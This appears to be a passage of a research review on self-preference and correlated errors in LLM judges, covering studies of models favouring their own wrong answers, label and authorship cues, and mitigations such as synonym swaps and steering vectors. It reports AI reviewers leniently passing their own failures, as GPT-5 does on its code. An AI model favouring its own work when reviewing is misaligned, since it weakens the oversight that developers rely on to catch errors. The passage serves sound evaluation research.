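Even models with no known connection often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on the HELM leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

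Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was tempting. Whatever the reason, a reviewer that chooses the same wrong option won't catch the error.

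Suppose a generator answers 100 questions wrongly, and a reviewer working alone would get 50 of them wrong too. The reviewer judges each of the generator's answers by comparing it with its own. If 60% of the reviewer's wrong answers match the generator's, it will approve 30 of the 100 errors. If its wrong answers were random, it would approve about 17. When its wrong answer differs from the generator's, it rejects the generator's answer for a bad reason, but the developer still gets a warning.

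Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. This overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

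After adjusting for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on HuggingFace. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, a larger effect than sharing a company. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

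Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether such similarity affects a judge's verdicts. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

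$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

A value of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. The calculation uses the probabilities the models give to every option, so two models that are wrong in different ways don't count as similar.

Nine judges then marked other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. More accurate models tend to resemble a good judge, which could explain the higher marks, so the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the model under review. The correlation between similarity and marks became weaker but remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by its small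 relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which matches the results of Kim and colleagues. The strongest available models are likely to catch the most errors as reviewers, but two strong models may share more blind spots than a strong model and a weaker one would. The weaker model is not necessarily the better reviewer, since it can differ from the generator by being wrong more often.

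All of this concerns models that answer questions, but Pombal and colleagues provide more direct evidence about reviewing, which is a slightly different task. They took five judges from five companies and looked only at criteria that every generator had failed, where the correct verdict was always "not met". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement was 0.31 for instructions such as "no commas", based on only 60 cases, and 0.15 for failed programming tests, based on 1,850. Judges from different companies tend to miss the same failures, but the tendency was fairly weak on code, so a second reviewer could catch failures that the first missed.

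A developer who has kept a record of past bugs can measure how much a different model adds to the generator's own fresh-context review. Both models review the code as it stood before the fixes, and the developer counts the bugs that each one finds and the bugs that both find. Running the generator's review twice provides a baseline, because a second review by the same model also finds some new bugs, and the different model has to find more than that.

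## How much of the measured bias is poor judging

A judge can look biased when it picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one only because it can't identify the right answer. For example, a model that treats rounding each share to the nearest cent as the correct way to split a bill will write a function that can lose a cent, and it will also approve that function when another model writes it.

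Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that poor judging can look like self-preference. Researchers can observe harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own worse answer, only on questions the judge answered badly, and those are mostly questions it finds hard. The paper compares the judge to a student who can't solve a problem in a written exam and, given the same problem as multiple choice, may guess or rely on superficial cues. A judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, and a study that counts those choices will report a large bias.

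On this view, the bill-splitting function needs a reviewer that understands rounding, or a program that adds up the shares. A different model with the same misconception about rounding would not help. The sceptics accept that self-preference exists, but they think most of what earlier studies measured was poor judging.

### Changing the author but keeping the mistake

To test this, Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. They took the maths, knowledge and programming tasks from Chen, Wei and colleagues, and the two sets of news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. The everyday instructions, truthfulness questions and translations came from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The ninth dataset was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that Mahbub and Feng used in 2025.

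The control starts with a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly. (On open-ended tasks, other LLMs decide which answer is worse.) The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers record the average probability that it votes for its own. They then replace the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the correct answer in place and ask again. The difference is the excess preference for its own work:

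$$\text{excess}=P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer})-P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

If several other models got the question wrong, the researchers average the results over those models. Both comparisons use the same question and the same correct answer, but in the second the judge has no answer of its own to favour.

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the findings lost their statistical significance. In the main results, 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset still showed a significant excess. These rows show how much the judges differed:

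| Judge | Dataset | Picks own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU (knowledge) | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU (knowledge) | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (knowledge) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

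(The fourth column is the third minus the fifth.)

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout looked about equally biased on QuALITY before the correction, even though Llama 3.1 8B was harder on its own wrong answers than on other models' and Scout was more lenient towards its own. A developer could not have told from the raw figures which model favours itself.

The 89.6% figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. In that average, a judge that turns out to be harder on itself counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets judges that remain biased. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, which still supports the sceptics' main point. But the average covers a particular collection of judges, many of them small, and is a poor guide to any one of them.

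### Stronger judges keep more of the bias

The results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, the collection of everyday instructions, show what the average hides. Here each model compares a worse answer with a better one from Llama 3.1 70B:

| Judge | Picks own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
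| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model performs at about chance level, whoever wrote the answer. The 32B model judges much better and picks its own worse answer less than half as often as the smallest model does, but it is about twice as likely to pick a worse answer when that answer is its own. Better judges make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes favour their own answers. The excess also rises with size on the knowledge questions, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B.

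The sceptics' advice to find a more competent judge is therefore right but incomplete. The 3B model picks other models' worse answers 43.7% of the time, about twice as often as the 32B model picks its own worse answers. Replacing the 32B model with the 3B one to avoid self-preference would probably let more bad answers through. But when the generator is the strongest model available, following the advice means letting it review itself, and the excess tends to be largest in that case.

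### Two wrong answers are not always equally wrong

The control is valid only if the substitute answer is as bad as the judge's own. A strong model's wrong answer may contain one subtle error, while a weaker model's wrong answer to the same question is nonsense. Even a fair judge would mistake the first for correct more often, and the control would count that difference as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues tried using only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over maths, programming and knowledge, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. With standard errors between 3 and 4 points, only the 72B model's excess is still clearly above zero. Some of the bias that remained after the main control may therefore also come from a difference in quality.

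A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it rates that answer as correct, whoever gives it. A judge that picked B will reject a substitute that says C, even though both are wrong. To control for this, the researchers ran a second check using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own version by 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5. Most of the other judges showed a preference close to zero or favoured the substitute.

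The error can also make self-preference look smaller than it is. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B wrote the substitutes for GPT-4's news summaries, and all three were released long after GPT-4. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, even when a third summary beat both. That could explain GPT-4's apparent bias against its own summaries, so the result is weak evidence against the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues reported.

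Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges were about as undecided when their own wrong answer was in the comparison as when another model's was. The correlation between the two cases was 0.85, with indecision measured by entropy, which is highest when the two votes are equally likely. They take this as a sign that uncertainty rather than favouritism drives the votes. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge leans towards. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer with 60% probability and for another model's wrong answer with 40% probability, the entropy is the same in both cases, despite a bias of 20 points.

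### Failures that are equally hard to spot

Pombal and colleagues faced the same objection to GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark. GPT-5 fails few tests, and its failures could be the ones that any judge would miss. The objection is partly right, since about 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges found relatively hard to assess, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

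The researchers therefore grouped the programs by how accurately the twelve judges had assessed them, and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each group. If difficulty explained all of the measured self-preference, the ratio would fall to about 1 in every group.

| Judge | All programs | Judges 50–60% accurate | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
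| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

GPT-5's ratio remained far above 1 on the harder programs. The 0 in the last column means that it passed none of its own failures there, out of about 70. It caught its own bugs when they were easy to see, so it did not approve its own code indiscriminately. For GPT-oss-120B, the apparent bias almost disappeared in the first group, where the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.8. The figures for the easier groups are imprecise. For example, GPT-5's 7.4 has an interval from 1.5 to 15.6.

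Sorting by the average judge's accuracy only partly answers the sceptics, because their argument is about what is hard for this particular judge. GPT-5 may have misread a problem that other models understood. A second test comes closer to the sceptics' control by keeping only criteria that both GPT-5 and one other strong model failed. GPT-5 still judges both outputs, and against the same requirement.

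| Other model | LiveCodeBench: ratio (95% interval) | HealthBench: ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 7.1 (3.9–23.5) | 1.30 (1.18–1.46) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 (3.1–12.8) | 1.46 (1.32–1.62) |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.3 (6.5–39.0) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

On medical conversations, when a reply failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 30% to 46% more likely to mark it as passed if the reply was its own. On code, the ratio was lower than the original 20 but still large. Each code comparison covers 209 to 247 tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but all three intervals are well above 1.

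When Pombal and colleagues compared each HealthBench judge only with models of similar quality, the apparent bias of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B largely disappeared. Gemma's ratio fell from 1.10 to 1.03 and Qwen's from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5 was not typical, as its ratio fell only from 1.54 to 1.38. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, because comparing it with better models had hidden a small bias.

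### Putting the two studies on the same scale

Roytburg and colleagues report that poor judging explains, on average, nine tenths of the bias, while the other study reports that a judge passes its own failures 20 times as often as comparable failures by other models. The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest. When this ratio is $R$, a share $1/R$ of the judge's false passes of its own work would have happened anyway, so the average result of Roytburg and colleagues corresponds to a ratio of roughly 1.1.

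| Evidence | Ratio | Share explained by poor judging |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the re-run studies | about 1.1 | 90% |
| Most judges on IFEval (instructions such as "no commas") | 1.03–1.15 | 87–97% |
| GPT-5 on HealthBench, criteria that both models fail | 1.30–1.46 | 68–77% |
| GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, tests that both models fail | 5.5–12.3 | 8–18% |

The conversion is rough because one study measures votes between two answers and the other measures verdicts on single criteria. Still, it suggests that the sceptics are right about most judges on most tasks, but that GPT-5 is an exception when it judges its own code.

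Roytburg and colleagues mainly tested models from 2024 or earlier choosing between pairs of answers, while Pombal and colleagues tested newer models applying lists of criteria. Llama 4 Scout is the only judge in both studies. Its pairwise result on QuALITY corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2, and its ratios with criteria were 1.17 on LiveCodeBench, 1.05 on IFEval and 0.80 on HealthBench. For this one judge, any bias is modest by both methods.

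A better experiment would have two equally capable models judge the same set of failed solutions, some written by each model. If one model's bugs are just hard to see, the other model should miss them too. OpenAI's two models, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, allow a rough version of this test on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 wrongly accepts 38% of its own failed solutions and 22% of GPT-oss-120B's, a gap of 16 percentage points. But GPT-oss-120B also accepts GPT-5's failed solutions more often than its own, by 10 points. That leaves only about 6 points that are specific to judges assessing their own work. The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves about 3 points.

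These small remainders are inconclusive because OpenAI's two models may both prefer each other's code and have trouble reading it, and the subtraction removes both effects. A decisive experiment would pair GPT-5 with an unrelated judge, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests where both models' programs fail with the same wrong output. Running it with yes-or-no criteria and then with pairs, and adding a few older judges, would show whether the format or the model generation matters more.

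### Gold judgments

Researchers have also tried to separate bias from quality by bringing in an outside opinion of how good each answer is. Yang and colleagues did this by selecting pairs of equal quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues keep all the pairs and subtract the outside opinion from the judge's:

$$\text{bias score}=\text{own win rate according to the judge}-\text{own win rate according to the gold judges}$$

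The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of them related to the models under test. In one AlpacaEval comparison, they gave Qwen2.5-72B a win rate of 54.5% against Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen slightly underrated itself at 52.3%, although comparing that figure only with Llama's 50.0% would suggest a small bias in its own favor.

Measured by the gold-judgment score, bias shrinks as models grow, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Roytburg and colleagues found the opposite trend when they applied the matched-wrong-answer control to the same released answers and preferences. The gold-judgment score compares the judge's verdicts with the gold judgments, so a judge that guesses gets a high score whenever its own answers are poor. If a model wins 8% of its comparisons under the gold judgments but guesses when it judges them itself, it will award itself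 about 50% and appear to have a bias of 42 points.

A model can also be biased and still score near zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model's answers should win 60 of 100 comparisons. As judge, it picks its own answer in 50 of those 60 and in 12 of the 40 it should lose. It therefore gives itself a 62% win rate, and its bias score is only 2 points, even though it wrongly favoured itself in 30% of the comparisons it should have lost.

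The gold judges can also be wrong. On 100 AlpacaEval comparisons, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 66% over its 8B version, and human annotators gave it 63%. But the judges and annotators agreed on only 74 of the individual comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 54 agreements at those win rates. The gold judges are therefore good enough to rank models, but too noisy to identify small biases.

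### A statistical model with human ratings

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human raters as the outside opinion. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers in total. Three trained raters scored every answer on qualities such as completeness and logical correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers.

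The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor adds to a score. Leaving out small adjustments for the quality being rated, it is

$$\text{judge's score}=\text{leniency}+\text{slope}\times\text{human score}+\text{self bonus}+\text{family bonus}$$

Each judge has its own leniency and slope, so a judge that is generous to all answers doesn't count as biased. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from related models. In one of the paper's simulated examples, the slope is 0.8 and the self bonus is 0.25, so when people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

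GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own work down, especially for faithfulness to a source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02, so the choice of judge could decide which ranked higher.

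These results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, replaced the human scores with other LLMs' scores and removed the two weakest models' answers. The main weakness is the human scores. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but almost every answer got high marks, which made chance agreement likely. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If raters miss some of the difference between a good answer and a very good one, a strong model's real advantage can show up in the regression as self-preference.

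The method also can't fully separate self-preference from poor judging, because it adjusts for how lenient a judge is overall but not for whether the judge could answer the particular question. A judge that gets a fact wrong in its own answer will tend to mark that answer as correct, and the regression will count this as self-preference. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bonus was highest for logical correctness, where a judge's own misconceptions would distort its scores most.

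### Whether more reasoning helps

If poor judging causes most of the measured bias, a judge that thinks longer should show less of it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that the bias fell when they let a judge reason step by step before its verdict. But their measure did not separate better judging from less favouritism, and studies that do separate them give mixed results.

Roytburg and colleagues gave five Llama and Qwen judges step-by-step prompts and applied the matched-wrong-answer control again. The average excess, in percentage points, changed as follows:

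| Task | Immediate verdict | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 4.8 | 2.1 |

The researchers call the effect inconsistent. The excess fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, which is more encouraging than "inconsistent" suggests, but it rose sharply on maths for two of the Qwen judges. The two columns also cover different numbers of questions (for Llama 3.3 70B on the knowledge test, 58 in the first and 591 in the second), so comparing them is not a clean before-and-after test.

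Explanations did not reliably help the judges that Yang and colleagues tested, and models trained for long reasoning can also be biased. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a bias score of 4.8 points for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. With 500 comparisons, these differences could easily be due to chance. QwQ-32B also had little room to overrate itself, because the gold judges gave it 92.4% of the wins.

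Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval is the clearest example of a judge becoming more accurate without becoming less biased. Pombal and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with reasoning effort set to low, while its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. Raising the effort further changed little, as with GPT-5. The intervals for Sonnet's two ratios overlap slightly, so reasoning may not have increased the bias. But it evidently didn't remove it, probably because the extra reasoning caught more mistakes in other models' work than in Sonnet's own.

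A developer can test whether reasoning helps a model catch its own bugs by measuring the model's false-pass rate on a sample of its known failures, with and without reasoning.

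## Recognising one's own text or sharing its beliefs

Poor judging explains only part of the bias, especially in strong judges. The rest has two likely causes. A model may recognise the bill-splitting function as its own, perhaps from the variable names or comment style, and give it more credit. Or it may favour the function because it still treats rounding each share to the nearest cent as the right way to split a bill.

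The right remedy depends on why the model favours its own code. If the model recognises the code as its own, a developer can disguise the code and keep the same reviewer. If the model approves the code because it shares the belief about rounding behind it, disguising the code won't help, and the developer needs a program that adds up the shares or a reviewer with a different belief about rounding.

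A judge that acts only on its beliefs would approve the same mistake from any author, so it isn't strictly favouring itself, but the result is just as bad for someone who wants to find bugs.

### Names and labels

Removing names is the simplest way to disguise who wrote an answer, but judges still favour their own work. Ansari and colleagues collected rankings of medical answers without names, using a prompt that told the judges not to guess who had written them. When the researchers repeated 200 of the questions with the model's name on every answer, the advantage that judges gave their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

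Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer effect of labels in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that there was no writing style to recognise. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

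Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. That advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same two scores. This counts against the idea that judges favour whatever matches their own taste, at least where no answer is right or wrong.

The researchers next took selections that each judge had scored about equally and described them as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges shifted in this direction, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

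Because the researchers assigned the labels, this is causal evidence that being told who wrote something changes a judge's verdict. It doesn't show that judges work out authorship when nobody tells them. In a second test, on research proposals, the "your own" label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility.

The two studies' results may differ because a model name is a weaker cue than the words "your own". A judge may not know which of eight model names is its own. Developers can sensibly leave out both cues as a precaution. A model that reviews its work in the original chat can also see that it wrote the work. A new session removes that cue, although Song found no clear benefit from a fresh context alone.

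### Changing two words

A judge may still recognise its own text after labels are removed. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether small changes to the wording would make a judge less biased. The study used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and four answer choices per question. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose an answer and wrote a short reason for it.

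The same models then judged pairs of answers, with access to the passage and the question. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They also kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, although that answer was right in 66%, while the weaker models chose their own answers less often than those answers were right. DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama 4 Scout overall, but a less accurate one when its own answer was wrong.

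In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Where the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between recognising it and preferring it was 0.63. This doesn't show that recognition caused the preference. A judge that can't reliably identify its own answer may pick the one it agrees with, and it would prefer that answer anyway.

To test for a causal link, Mahbub and Feng had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Recognition fell, and the judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The same happened with four further judges, for which the paper gives exact figures:

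| Judge | Picks own wrong answer: original | After two synonyms | Recognises own answer: original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms could have lowered the bias just by making the answers worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng had judges compare the same altered answers when neither answer in the pair was the judge's own, and the judges' preferences changed much less. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers with their altered versions, five people per answer, and showed no preference for either version. Wording therefore seems to affect a judge's preference more when the answer is its own.

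But the improvement is small. All four judges in the table still picked their own wrong answers at more than 90% of the original rate. Mistral's results also fit the recognition theory poorly. It hardly ever identified its own answers, yet it had the highest rate of harmful self-preference and improved the most. Either the recognition question misses something that affects Mistral's verdicts, or the synonyms work partly by some means other than preventing recognition.

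Disguising a judge's own answer can also make the judge less accurate when that answer is right. Across all their own answers, right and wrong, six of the nine judges became more accurate, with Llama 3.1 8B gaining the most at 5.4%. Accuracy fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five original judges, whose own answers were usually right.

### Two answers in the same style

A judge that relies on style to recognise its own answer should be unable to do so if both answers are written the way it writes. To give both answers the judge's style, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer without changing its meaning.

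The judges became better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often than before, the opposite of what Mahbub and Feng expected. They conclude that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, judges rely on content and favour the answer they agree with. A judge that believes the answer is B will identify B as its own and prefer it.

This explanation fits the results, but the paraphrases may also have weakened the rival's argument. A judge may write a weaker argument for an answer it would mark wrong, and the annotators did not check the paraphrases, only the synonyms. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would be a fairer test, because neither answer would depend on the judge's writing.

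Another test compared the judge's preference for its own writing style with its preference for answers it agreed with. The judge wrote a new reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then chose between the option it agreed with, argued by the rival, and the option it disagreed with, argued in its own words.

The three stronger models (the two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to choose the correct option after writing the reason for it. The two weaker models became less accurate, because the rival's reasoning made their original wrong answer more convincing. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that strong models recognise their own writing and follow it even when it contradicts their original choice.

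A simpler explanation for both results is that judges choose the better argument. A strong model probably argues for the correct option better than its rival does, and a weak model probably argues for the wrong option worse than its rival does. To rule this out, a third judge would have to rate the same reasons. Until that is done, the crossed test is only weak evidence that style outweighs belief.

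### Rewritten code

Mahbub and Feng also tried disguising code. They took incorrect short Python programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B for tasks that another model had solved correctly. A third model, Qwen3-Coder, rewrote the incorrect programs in a different style, for example by replacing a loop with a more compact expression. They discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original program's on any test.

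Llama 3.3 became noticeably better at choosing the rival's correct program:

| Rival | Picks the correct program: original | After rewriting | Recognises own program: original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7% | 54.5% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
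| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 13.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

The gains in accuracy don't match the drops in recognition. Accuracy more than doubled against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where recognition barely changed, and stayed the same against Phi-3.5 Mini, where recognition fell the most. Llama 3.1 improved against three rivals and showed no change against the other three.

The samples are tiny, so these patterns may be noise. The figures for Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, match four and then five correct choices out of six. Rewriting may also make a bug easier for any reader to see, or make the code less attractive to any reader, and the code experiment had no outside judges to check for this. The experiment suggests that restyling code before self-review is worth trying, but not that recognition is why it works.

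### Recognition and familiarity under checkable criteria

Pombal and colleagues looked for the same link in judges that apply yes-or-no criteria. They asked each of the nine judges with public weights whether it had written each output, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for the judge's own outputs that it recognised and those it didn't.

| Benchmark | Own outputs the judge recognises | Own outputs it does not recognise |
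|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval (instructions such as "no commas") | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

On code, the judges were lenient towards their own work only when they recognised it, and otherwise they were stricter with it than with other models' work. On IFEval, the results hardly differed between work they recognised and work they didn't.

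This evidence is correlational too, because nobody controlled which outputs the judges recognised. A judge that finds a program convincing may be more likely both to claim it as its own and to pass it. Length could also explain part of the gap between 1.88 and 0.72. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter, probably because long programs are harder to check, and judges may also recognise them more easily. GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio on code, was not among the nine judges.

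A judge could also favour familiar text without recognising who wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each word of a text easy to predict. For a text of $N$ words or word fragments, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word before seeing it. If the model gives every word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every word one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model usually writes words that it considers likely, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. Earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues summarise, found that LLM judges rate low-perplexity answers more highly than people do.

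If familiarity explained all the bias, a judge would treat its own work and equally familiar work by others alike. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the outputs each judge assessed into four groups by perplexity. In the most familiar group, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 (interval 1.10 to 2.61). It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, where there was little bias to explain. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

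Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the bias on code, but it may explain some of it. A quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may still be the most familiar ones in it.

### Changing the judge from the inside

Researchers can try to change how the judge processes the text instead of disguising it. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with steering vectors in *Breaking the Mirror*. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, which determine what the model writes next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction.

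In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better. Llama's vote for its own summary counted as justified if the majority agreed and unjustified if it didn't.

One way to build the vector is to average the activations for unbiased verdicts and subtract the average for biased ones:

$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{unbiased}}-\bar{h}_{\text{biased}}$$

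If each list had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 5) for unbiased verdicts and (4, 4) for biased ones, the vector would be (−2, 1). The researchers added a small multiple of this vector to one of the model's middle layers while the model judged. The other method starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it step by step until the model is more likely to give the desired verdict. They built each kind of vector twice, once with prompts that told Llama which summary it had written and once with prompts that didn't.

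Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes, but they also reversed many of the justified ones:

| Intervention | Unjustified votes for own summary reversed | Justified votes for own summary reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
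| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the majority's verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

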